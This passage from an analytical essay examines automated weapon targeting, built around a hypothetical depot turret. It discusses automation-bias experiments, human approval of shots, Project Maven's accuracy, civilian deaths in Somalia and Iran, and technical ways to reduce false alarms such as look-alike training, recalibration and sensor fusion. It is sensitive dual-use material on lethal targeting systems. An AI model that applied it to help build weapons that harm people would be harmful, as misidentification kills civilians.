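A person can also make the first mistake and the software catch it. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, propose software that cannot choose targets and can only stop attacks on people and things that the law protects, such as a hospital marked with a red cross. There are four combinations:

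| | The software recognises the hospital | The software misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **The person recognises the hospital** | Nobody attacks | The person holds fire |
| **The person takes it for a military target** | The software stops the attack | The weapon hits the hospital |

The depot turret works in the opposite order, since the software proposes the shot and the person can stop it. In both arrangements, a harmless target comes under fire only if the person and the software are both wrong. How often that happens depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If the person fails to recognise 5 per cent of hospitals, the software fails to recognise 10 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, the weapon fires on 0.5 per cent of them. If the software fails to recognise every hospital that the person does, it adds no protection and the figure stays at 5 per cent.

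A person may fail to catch the software's mistake if both rely on the same sensor. Devitt and colleagues note that a coloured marking, such as a red cross, may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. Software that receives the same infrared picture may well miss it too. The researchers therefore propose that hospitals send their positions over a separate communications network, so that the pilot has information that does not depend on the picture.

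A second check sometimes stops a justified attack because the software has wrongly marked a military target as protected. Devitt and colleagues expect this to be rare unless an enemy causes it on purpose, for example by painting a red cross on a tank. They also describe the software as a safety net that takes nothing away from what a person would do, which is probably too optimistic. A pilot who expects the software to warn about every hospital may look less carefully when no warning comes, and then the top right cell of the table is no longer safe.

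### How often people follow bad advice

The careless pilot would be showing one form of automation bias. Psychologists call it an error of *omission* when someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and an error of *commission* when someone acts on a wrong output. A guard who approves a shot at the box makes an error of commission, which is the kind most of the military experiments have studied.

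The most alarming results come from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants playing drone operators saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants chose which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, chose again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

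When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory (135 people) and 67.3 per cent online (423 people). Their first answers had been right 72 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 65 per cent online. After the robot disagreed, their final answers were right 54 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 41 per cent online. The online participants could do worse than a coin toss because a robot that disagrees at random with people who are usually right will usually be wrong.

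These participants could check the robot's advice only against their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. They also never learned who had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Following the robot would have been sensible if it had been that good. The experiment is strong evidence that unsure people defer to a machine, but a guard with live video is in a better position to check the advice.

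Two details carry over to the depot. Participants gave way to a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box in 65.1 per cent of cases and to a talking humanoid in 67.9 per cent, so the robot's appearance hardly mattered, and a label on a screen may be enough to persuade a guard. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. A guard who first decides for himself that an object is harmless may therefore be harder to sway, but at the depot he sees the label before he decides.

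In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

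People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With advice from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to consider the advice.

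A newer study looks directly at the mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful look could settle the matter. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and the public in 18.2 per cent. (The paper also gives 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, apparently because those figures include rounds in which the algorithm was right.)

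Even the higher figures understate how much bad advice sways people, because a person who had already made the algorithm's mistake could not switch to it. If first answers were right as often as in practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for the public), the cadets gave up a correct answer about 11 per cent of the time when the algorithm contradicted it, and the public about 35 per cent. At the cadets' rate, a depot guard would approve a wrong shot roughly every five days. A guard with a real gun might take more care than a student in a 12-minute survey, but would also be more tired.

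It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, which is plausible, but the cadets also took the survey three years later than the public and were better at recognising the aircraft. In a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, AI knowledge had no significant effect on following wrong advice. This does not fit well with the earlier curve, although this sample was much smaller.

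The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is doubtful because the algorithm was right in only about half the rounds, so people would have had to reject around nine in ten of its correct answers. The count probably includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

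People seem much warier when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But few people would admit to doing that, and a guard who distrusts a machine's moral advice may still trust it to identify objects.

A better recogniser could make the guard less reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more of these errors when software is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the depot cut its false alarms from two a day to one every five days, but the guard, now rarely seeing one, approved 50 per cent of them instead of 5, there would still be a wrong shot every ten days.

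### The guard who stops believing the turret

The guard is more likely to learn the opposite habit from the depot's current turret. Studies have found that people trust an accurate machine more than an inaccurate one, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. In one of its examples, participants sorted items from a production line with a machine's help and learned after each decision whether the item was faulty. The guard gets similar feedback, and in 202 out of 203 cases the turret was wrong.

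The operator could refuse every alarm without looking and be right 99.5 per cent of the time. He would never shoot a box or a lost driver, but he would also never stop an intruder, which is what the depot bought the gun to do.

The rarity of real intruders makes this worse. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as the watch goes on, and later experiments found that searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. This is partly boredom and partly a reasonable adjustment, because someone who expects a box should want stronger evidence before deciding that he sees an intruder. If this guard approved only 60 per cent of the shots at real intruders, one would get past the gun about every eight months, compared with about one every 27 years for the turret alone.

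With a human on the loop, the turret fires unless a guard stops it, so a guard who has learned to ignore false alarms will let it shoot at boxes.

Distrust can also lead people to fire on something the machine has correctly identified as harmless. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and acted on their own mistaken judgment.

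Within a month, the same guard may dismiss a real intruder after two quiet weeks and approve a shot at a harmless moving object after a warning that an attack is likely.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

In October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a firearm. About eight police cars arrived, officers pointed guns at the pupil, 16-year-old Taki Allen, and handcuffed him, and no one fired. The software had no weapon attached, but people were supposed to check its alerts, much as the guard checks the turret's.

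*AI Misfire* (Underhill, 2025) relays the BBC's report that human reviewers caught the mistake when they checked the alert and found no threat. The principal did not see their update and contacted the school's resource officer, who called the local police.

Omnilert told the BBC that it regretted the incident but that its system had "operated as designed". It said that its human verification had worked and that the failure came later, in the handover. The company has an interest in blaming the handover, but the BBC's sequence of events supports it on that point. The statement is less convincing as a defence of the design, because if the principal could act on an alert that reviewers had rejected, the alert must have reached her before their decision or without it. The reviewers were in effect on the loop, because the response went ahead unless someone noticed their cancellation. If the system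 had held the alert until they approved it, a missed message would have meant that no police came.

With that safer design, the school would lose the time the reviewers took if the gun were real. The depot faces the same choice between having a person in the loop and on the loop, and a school may reasonably want an early warning. But the first message could still have included a note that it was unchecked and an instruction for staff to wait for the review before calling armed officers.

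The county police said that their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had at the time. This may be true, but a false alarm is dangerous once it reaches people who can't check it, because an officer who is told that a pupil has a gun has no reason to suspect that the pupil is holding crisps.

### Does an approval button give control?

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None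 represented the Pentagon or a weapon maker, so the hearing is a better source for the criticism than for their response to it.

The worry about speed has some basis in how armies now choose targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a system called Maven, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If they handled as many targets as the earlier cell, each person had a hundred times as many to deal with. Some of the saved work was surely clerical, but some may have been checking targets.

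One widely repeated example of rushed approval is disputed. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on each target proposed by the Lavender system. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, point instead to the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders set the threshold.

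Aerospace America's *Human judgment in the age of autonomous warfare* defends human approval, arguing that Congress should require human oversight of every decision to use lethal force and leave the final say to responsible operators. Kahn and colleagues reply to the critics that the cadets' results suggest training can reduce automation bias. Neither argument shows that a particular operator has the time or information to decide well, though the critics' argument does not show that approval is useless.

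The gate example partly supports the defenders. A guard who wrongly approves 5 per cent of false alarms is a poor safeguard, but he still prevents 19 wrong shots out of 20. Wrong shots can increase, though, if the depot relies on him to justify a machine that raises more false alarms. Suppose the manager lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 to catch a few more intruders, because a human checks every shot anyway. False alarms rise from two a day to 20, and the same guard now approves a wrong shot every day instead of every ten days. With ten times as many false alarms to check, he would probably approve a larger share of them.

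When the maker of a gun like Bullfrog cites the operator who approves each shot as a safeguard, a buyer should ask what share of false alarms such operators refuse and what they can see when they decide. A depot could measure the refusal rate by disconnecting the gun and playing recorded false alarms to its guards without telling them which were recordings. A buyer could not learn either fact from a log showing that a human approved every shot.

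The American directive on autonomy in weapons may soon change. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that different weapons would carry different levels of risk. One of his examples was an interceptor in space that would have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, which would give a person less time to approve the shot than the guard has to examine a cardboard box.

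## Do soldiers misidentify targets less often than machines?

In the best-known comparison, soldiers recognised tanks more reliably than the US military's software, which did much worse in snow. The comparison's figures are from early 2024, and nobody seems to have published newer ones of the same kind. Soldiers at war also misidentify people, often with terrible results, but the records don't show whether software would have done better.

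### A machine with nothing to lose

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that armed robots could eventually spare more civilians than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can risk being destroyed while it waits to be surer of its target. It doesn't get tired, panic or want revenge. It also avoids what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin's example was the US warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988. He expected robots to do better than people, though not perfectly, and at first only in narrow roles.

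Self-preservation can greatly change the decision to fire. Suppose a soldier at the depot gate considers his own death as bad as killing an innocent person. By the rule for when firing is justified, he should shoot anyone who is more likely than not about to kill him. If losing an unmanned turret is only a thousandth as bad as killing an innocent person, the turret should fire only when the probability of an attack reaches 99.9 per cent. The difference shrinks if people are asleep behind the gate, because an attacker who is spared could kill them.

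Somebody also has to program a turret to wait. The depot turret fires as soon as its rules allow, however little danger it is in. A soldier who fires a gun from a control room, as Israeli soldiers did with Sentry Tech, is no more at risk than a robot's owner, so an army can make it safe to wait without removing the person.

Good evidence supports Arkin's point that people can be bad at identifying targets. CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant just after a firefight. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many civilians soldiers had looked at and left alone. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique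 of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally.

### A Ranger's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a misidentification of his own. In August 2009, his platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

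The exhausted men expected an enemy and believed they had found one, which seems to strongly support Arkin's argument. Ramos concludes almost the opposite, that a person should still make the decision, although he thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where little would confuse them. On the ground, he says, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and context to judge which.

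Ramos's own story doesn't support that conclusion very well. He had context, experience and trusted men with good scopes, and his judgment still failed. His three sources may also have been less independent than they seemed, because a sniper who has heard that the enemy is coming is more likely to think he sees them. Software fed the same reports would probably have made the same mistake. A reliable display of where the other Rangers were would have helped either Ramos or the software.

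Paul Scharre's earlier book *Army of None* opens with a better example of human judgment. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a false alarm. He was right, and he had relied on knowledge of how a nuclear war would start, which the satellites did not have. But three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. People on either side of the argument can therefore choose a case that supports their view.

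*Crimes of Dispassion* replies to Arkin on moral grounds, arguing that systematic killing has its own dangers and has been a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Fear and anger make some soldiers shoot, but pity makes others hesitate, and a machine feels none of these. This is a good reason to doubt that killing without emotion is always more humane, but it has little bearing on whether a recogniser can tell a box from a person.

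### The same mistake at 500 gates

Every copy of a program makes the same mistakes. Suppose 500 depots switch to a new packaging supplier, and one night a new box blows towards each gate. If each gate has a guard with an independent 1 per cent chance of shooting at the box, about five guards will shoot, and there is less than a 1 per cent chance that none will. Suppose instead that each gate has a turret running identical software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that this software mistakes the box for a threat. Most likely no turret fires, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 500 do.

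The guards and the turrets both average five wrong shots. Most people would still prefer five wrong shots to a small chance of 500, especially if the object might be a person. But one software update can correct all 500 turrets, while guards have to learn one by one. Guards can also share a mistake if their army teaches every crew to trust its system, as the US Army taught its Patriot crews before 2003.

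### What a fair test needs

A fair test would show soldiers and software the same scenes, many of them harmless, and count both the tanks each recognises and the lorries each mistakes for tanks.

Soldiers and machines also have to be tested under the same time limit, which should be the one people would have in the field. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that US Army leaders hope units will be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. Split among the 20 people in the targeting cell she studied, that would give each person 72 seconds per decision. A soldier who did well with ten minutes per picture might do much worse at that pace.

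The test must also give missed threats and false positives the same relative weight for soldiers and machines, since fear of blame can change how much evidence a soldier needs before calling something a threat. Testers could specify those weights for both, or compare their false positives at the same detection rate.

Finally, the test should include soldiers and software working together, because few armies will use only one. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula argues that such weapons can make the use of force more ethical, but he assumes experienced operators who know the laws of war, so his claim is partly about people and weapons working together. Bo (2025), replying to Heller, rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons as flawed. One good reason to agree with her is that people choose the training pictures, the threshold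 and where to place the weapon, so human error can also cause the machine's mistakes.

### Soldiers against Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses software to find possible targets in drone video and satellite pictures. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps confirmed the choice, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

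The usual figures for this comparison come from an early 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose rate dropped below 30 per cent in snow. These figures favour the soldiers, but they are far from a fair test because, as usually quoted, they don't include how many other vehicles each side mistook for tanks, how long the soldiers had, or how well the soldiers did in snow.

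They also leave out the team, whose performance depends on how it combines the two answers. Suppose soldiers and software make independent mistakes, and each takes 5 per cent of lorries for tanks (an invented figure):

| Who has to say "tank" | Tanks recognised | Lorries mistaken for tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 84% | 5% |
| Maven alone | 60% | 5% |
| Both | 50% | 0.25% |
| Either | 94% | 9.75% |

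A team that fires only when the soldier and the machine both identify a tank shoots far fewer lorries than the soldier alone, but misses half the tanks. If either identification is enough, the team finds nearly every tank but makes almost twice as many mistakes about lorries. Real teams would do worse because the soldier and the machine would make some of the same mistakes, and automation bias would increase the number they share.

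The drop in accuracy in snow is a case of distribution shift, and other accounts of Maven describe the same weakness. Soldiers told Probasco's team that the algorithms got worse when the weather changed, but that the developers quickly improved them. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that the system had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. According to the same book, the first Maven models detected less than 30 per cent of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

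More recent reports are mostly about speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. That count doesn't show how many of them were the right targets. Recognition software has improved a lot since 2024, so the 60 per cent figure is probably too low for a new system, but outsiders can't say by how much.

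### More strikes in Somalia

If Maven made targeting more accurate, civilian deaths per strike might have dropped after it arrived. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for such a change in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. He used records kept by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts:

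| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by a factor of 1.3, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap of about that size roughly a quarter of the time.

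The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that commanders had to be nearly certain of hitting the target and sparing civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The "before" period therefore includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Starting the count in April 2017 would keep the rules more constant, but would leave only eight months of strikes before Maven.

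The records also have gaps. Airwars includes alleged strikes that the United States has not acknowledged, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other forces may have carried out some of them. The official count is not much more reliable. According to The Intercept (2020), by early 2020 the US military had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. A Pentagon investigation described by Pulitzer Center (2023) found that those who carried out that strike had followed standard procedures.

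Above all, nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. Shabibi acknowledges this and names the other possible causes. He fairly concludes that there is no evidence of reduced harm, but these records could hardly have revealed a modest reduction. The Intercept's headline for the same analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing but easy to misread as a claim that AI caused the rise.

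Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm, and the US military rejected his claim. In a test of recognition, this would count as a success for Maven and a miss for the people, because there was a vehicle. The fatal mistake was to treat it as a threat. If Maven had missed the vehicle too, the men would probably have got home.

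### The school in Minab

Early in the 2026 war, a US missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, and many critics blamed AI. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the error was human. According to this account, analysts had listed a Revolutionary Guard compound as a target and failed to notice the new walls and separate entrance that showed part of it had become a school. They also missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database.

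The account relies on unnamed former officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Much of it reconstructs what would normally have happened, such as a human review in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for software to compare old and new satellite pictures. His claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this error is plausible, since an internet search could have found the school, but it is a guess. On 31 March, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) said the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played a role.

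Even if Albergotti's sources are right, the human and machine roles are not clearly separate. Military Times describes the problem as outdated information, maintained by people, that went into Maven. A system that recognised targets perfectly could still have guided the missile to the building on the list.

### The guard as a yardstick

Most of these figures concern tanks in satellite pictures or strikes in a war, and none applies to the depot. A turret that recognises 60 or even 99 per cent of tanks may still mistake a tumbling box for a person. A guard at a gate also differs from a soldier in combat, because he has not spent twenty hours in a firefight and can shout, switch on a light or walk over and look.

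What a soldier should be allowed to use in a test depends on the test's purpose. To compare his eyesight with the recogniser, the test should show him only the same 21 by 13 pixels that the recogniser receives. To decide whether a soldier or the turret should guard the gate, the depot should let both use everything they would have on duty.

People set a high standard for not shooting at harmless objects. If 2,000 harmless objects pass a gate every day and its guards wrongly shoot at one every ten years, their error rate is one in 7.3 million. The turret wrongly reports one in 1,000 as a threat, which would be two a day at this gate. The guards' record is hypothetical, but a depot would quickly replace guards who shot at two harmless objects a day.

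## What reduces false positives, and what does it cost?

The largest measured reductions come from systems that combine different kinds of sensor and track how an object moves. At one fenced site in the United States, such a system reduced more than 150,000 unwanted sensor alarms over six months to one. In other tests, extra training on harmless look-alikes removed most of a recogniser's mistakes about unfamiliar objects. These methods usually miss some intruders, take extra time or require extra land. Limits on what the gun may do after an alarm do more to protect a lost lorry driver, because the turret already labels the driver correctly.

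### Training on harmless look-alikes

Developers can collect images of harmless things that the recogniser mistakes for threats, label them as harmless and train it again. They call these images *hard negatives*. For the depot, they would film cardboard and tarpaulins blowing over dark tarmac and label the footage "nothing of interest".

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, tried this on YOLOv10, a detector fast enough for live video. They gathered about 2,000 pictures of things that resemble the detector's classes but don't belong to them, and trained it to treat them as background. Then they ran it on sets of 1,000 pictures that contained none of its classes, so every detection was a mistake. The filter in the table is a separate check for unfamiliar objects.

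| Detector trained on | Objects in the test | Mistakes before | With filter only | With look-alike training only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scenes | Similar to known classes | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| Road scenes | Very different | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| Everyday photographs | Similar to known classes | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| Everyday photographs | Very different | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |

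On road scenes, the training alone removed 81 per cent of the mistakes about similar objects. It lowered average accuracy on the known classes by about one percentage point. Even that small drop could matter at a gate, for example if it came mostly from errors on people lying flat, who look most like boxes. Wu and colleagues found no noticeable loss for small or partly hidden objects, but they suspect that the detector was already too poor at those to get much worse.

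If the same training removed 81 per cent of the depot's two false alarms a day, the depot would have one false alarm every two or three days, and one alarm in 39 would be real instead of one in 203. The actual gain would be smaller because some of the false alarms are about lost drivers.

Training on look-alikes can also do little to reduce false positives. *PERSIST* (2026), a paper on software that finds the cuts in films, describes a detector trained on computer-made examples of things that resemble cuts. On real film, with the detection rate held equal, its false positives dropped only from 2,665 to 2,447. Mistakes about captions rose from 181 to 196, although the training included 4,024 caption examples. Detecting film cuts is very different from guarding a depot gate, but the result is a reason to film real boxes blowing in the wind rather than rely on computer-made examples.

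Training on too many harmless pictures can also make a detector worse. In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), a study of cameras that look for rubbish in rivers, detectors improved when empty backgrounds made up 20 per cent of the training set, but larger shares diluted the examples of rubbish.

Some newer detectors let users add examples of harmless look-alikes without retraining. With *T-Rex-Omni* (2025), a user supplies pictures of things to ignore, and the software lowers an object's score based on how closely it resembles the nearest match. A depot could add pictures of new packaging the day it arrives, but an intruder crouching under a matching box would also get a lower score.

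### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration changes the scores so that they agree better with how often the recogniser is right. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by the same constant before the softmax step. Developers choose the constant by trying values on labelled pictures. With a constant of 2, the box's raw numbers of 2.4, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5 become 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.25, and its score for "person" becomes:

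e^1.2 ÷ (e^1.2 + e^0.5 + e^0.1 + e^−0.25) = 3.32 ÷ 6.85 = 0.48

That is below the depot's threshold of 0.60, so this look at the box would no longer count. But the intruder who scored 0.67 would fall below the threshold too, and if the depot lowered it to catch him, the box would count again. The method never changes which label comes first and barely changes how objects rank against each other, so it can't do much to separate boxes from people. Its benefit is a score that a person can interpret. It takes almost no computing time, but it needs labelled pictures from the gate, and new ones when conditions change.

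Setting separate thresholds for different groups of objects can do more. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, studied a score for how familiar an object looks, with a threshold meant to keep 95 per cent of known objects. They grouped detections in everyday photographs by size and by whether the edge of the picture cut off the object. A single threshold wrongly rejected 0.05 per cent of known objects in one group and 20.1 per cent in another, and it let through 80.2 per cent of unknown objects. Comparing each object only with known objects of similar size reduced that last figure to 40.7 per cent, with no retraining. A gate has a similar problem, because a distant intruder always looks small and a single threshold may not suit objects of that size.

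### Letting the system answer "I do not know"

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that a recogniser may ignore an unknown object or give it a known label with a high score. A filter adds a third possible result, "unknown". Before choosing a label, the recogniser turns each image patch into a long list of numbers, called its *features*. The filter measures how far these features are from those of known objects, and outputs "unknown" if the distance is too great.

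In an example from Lee and colleagues, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. The filter gave the giraffe a familiarity rank of 0.002, lower than almost every known object of similar size and position, while a real horse got 0.92. A zebra, which looked more like a horse, passed the filter. Only a test would show whether the filter would reject the depot's box, as it did the giraffe, or pass it, as it did the zebra.

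With the filter set to keep 95 per cent of known objects, between 14 and 44 per cent of unknown ones still got through, depending on the pictures. With the ordinary softmax score set the same way, 72 to 81 per cent got through. The filter's true error rate may be slightly lower, because the standard test pictures contain errors. Wu and colleagues found that about 13 per cent of the detections in one supposedly unknown set were really of known classes, which inflated the share let through by 6 to 10 percentage points.

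The setting would also make the depot's turret miss more intruders. If the filter rejected 5 per cent of the intruders the turret now detects, the turret would miss one about every four and a half years instead of every 27. In everyday photographs, Lee and colleagues' method was worst at separating known from unknown objects when the objects were smallest, and the depot's box is very small, at 21 by 13 pixels.

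Labeling an object "unknown" helps only if the turret then holds fire and alerts someone. An attacker in unfamiliar clothing or an unfamiliar vehicle would also be labeled unknown, so a system that ignored unknown objects would produce fewer false positives but more false negatives.

### Two sensors with different weaknesses

Suppose a radar and a thermal camera each misread 1 per cent of harmless objects, and the turret raises an alarm only when both report a threat. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for:

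0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one object in 10,000

Suppose a radar and a thermal camera each mistake 1 per cent of harmless objects for threats. At 2,000 harmless objects a day, either sensor alone would produce 20 false alarms a day. If an alarm requires both sensors to detect a threat and their errors are independent, there is one false alarm every five days. If both sensors misclassify the same objects, there are still 20 a day. If the thermal camera misclassifies 30 per cent of the objects that the radar misclassifies, both are wrong about 0.3 per cent of objects, or six a day.

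Requiring both sensors to agree also means more misses, as with the soldier and Maven. If each sensor independently detects 90 per cent of intruders, only 81 per cent of intruders will be detected by both.

Combining thermal and radar sensors helps a turret rule out a dry cardboard box, which is no warmer than the air and reflects radar weakly. It helps less with a deer, which is warm, solid and moving.

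Sandia National Laboratories and the firm Management Sciences have developed this idea for nuclear power stations under the name Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA). Its software combines detections from several sensors into tracks and raises an alarm when a track moves purposefully towards the site. Russell (2025) writes in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* that the funding programme also studies remotely operated weapons for nuclear sites. As an example of how sensors can compensate for each other, he says a radar will detect an intruder that a camera pointed into the sun will miss.

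*Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) reports that radar and video software at a site with two fences produced more than 150,000 nuisance alarms (alarms that no intruder caused) between July and December 2015, and DMA passed one on. At a desert site, the sensors produced as many in 28 hours, and DMA passed none on. These ratios overstate DMA's benefit, because a sensor set to high sensitivity may log one swaying bush thousands of times. The depot's five-in-eight rule would also remove most such flicker.

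The number of remaining alarms is a better measure, and it varied a lot between sites. Russell (2023), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, counted 20 nuisance alarms in 23.9 days in one detection zone, or 0.8 a day, all caused by wildlife rather than weather or foliage. Beside Lake Michigan, DMA again suppressed alarms from weather and waves, but wildlife set off more alarms than the rules for such perimeters allow. We would expect this from the arithmetic, since an animal is a real object that both sensors can detect.

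*Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports that the system detected all 35 walkers, all 35 runners and all 70 crawlers in the desert, so the drop in false positives did not obviously come from missing people. These are the developers' own tests, however, and the US nuclear regulator has asked for an assessment in which people try to get past the system.

Sandia's drone tests are closer to the work of a gun like Bullfrog. Over 95 flights, Russell compared three radars alone with the same radars joined to a receiver that listens for a drone's radio signals:

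| Radar | Drones detected, alone | With receiver | Nuisance alarms a day, alone | With receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magos | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
| EchoGuard | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| EchoShield | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

The software decides when to require sensors to agree and when to accept a detection from one alone. False positives and missed detections both fell, which changing a threshold could not have achieved. The radio receiver alone raised no nuisance alarms but detected only 25 per cent of the drones. It can't detect drones that navigate without radio, such as the ones without antennas that Ukrainian investigators recovered.

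### Waiting to see how it moves

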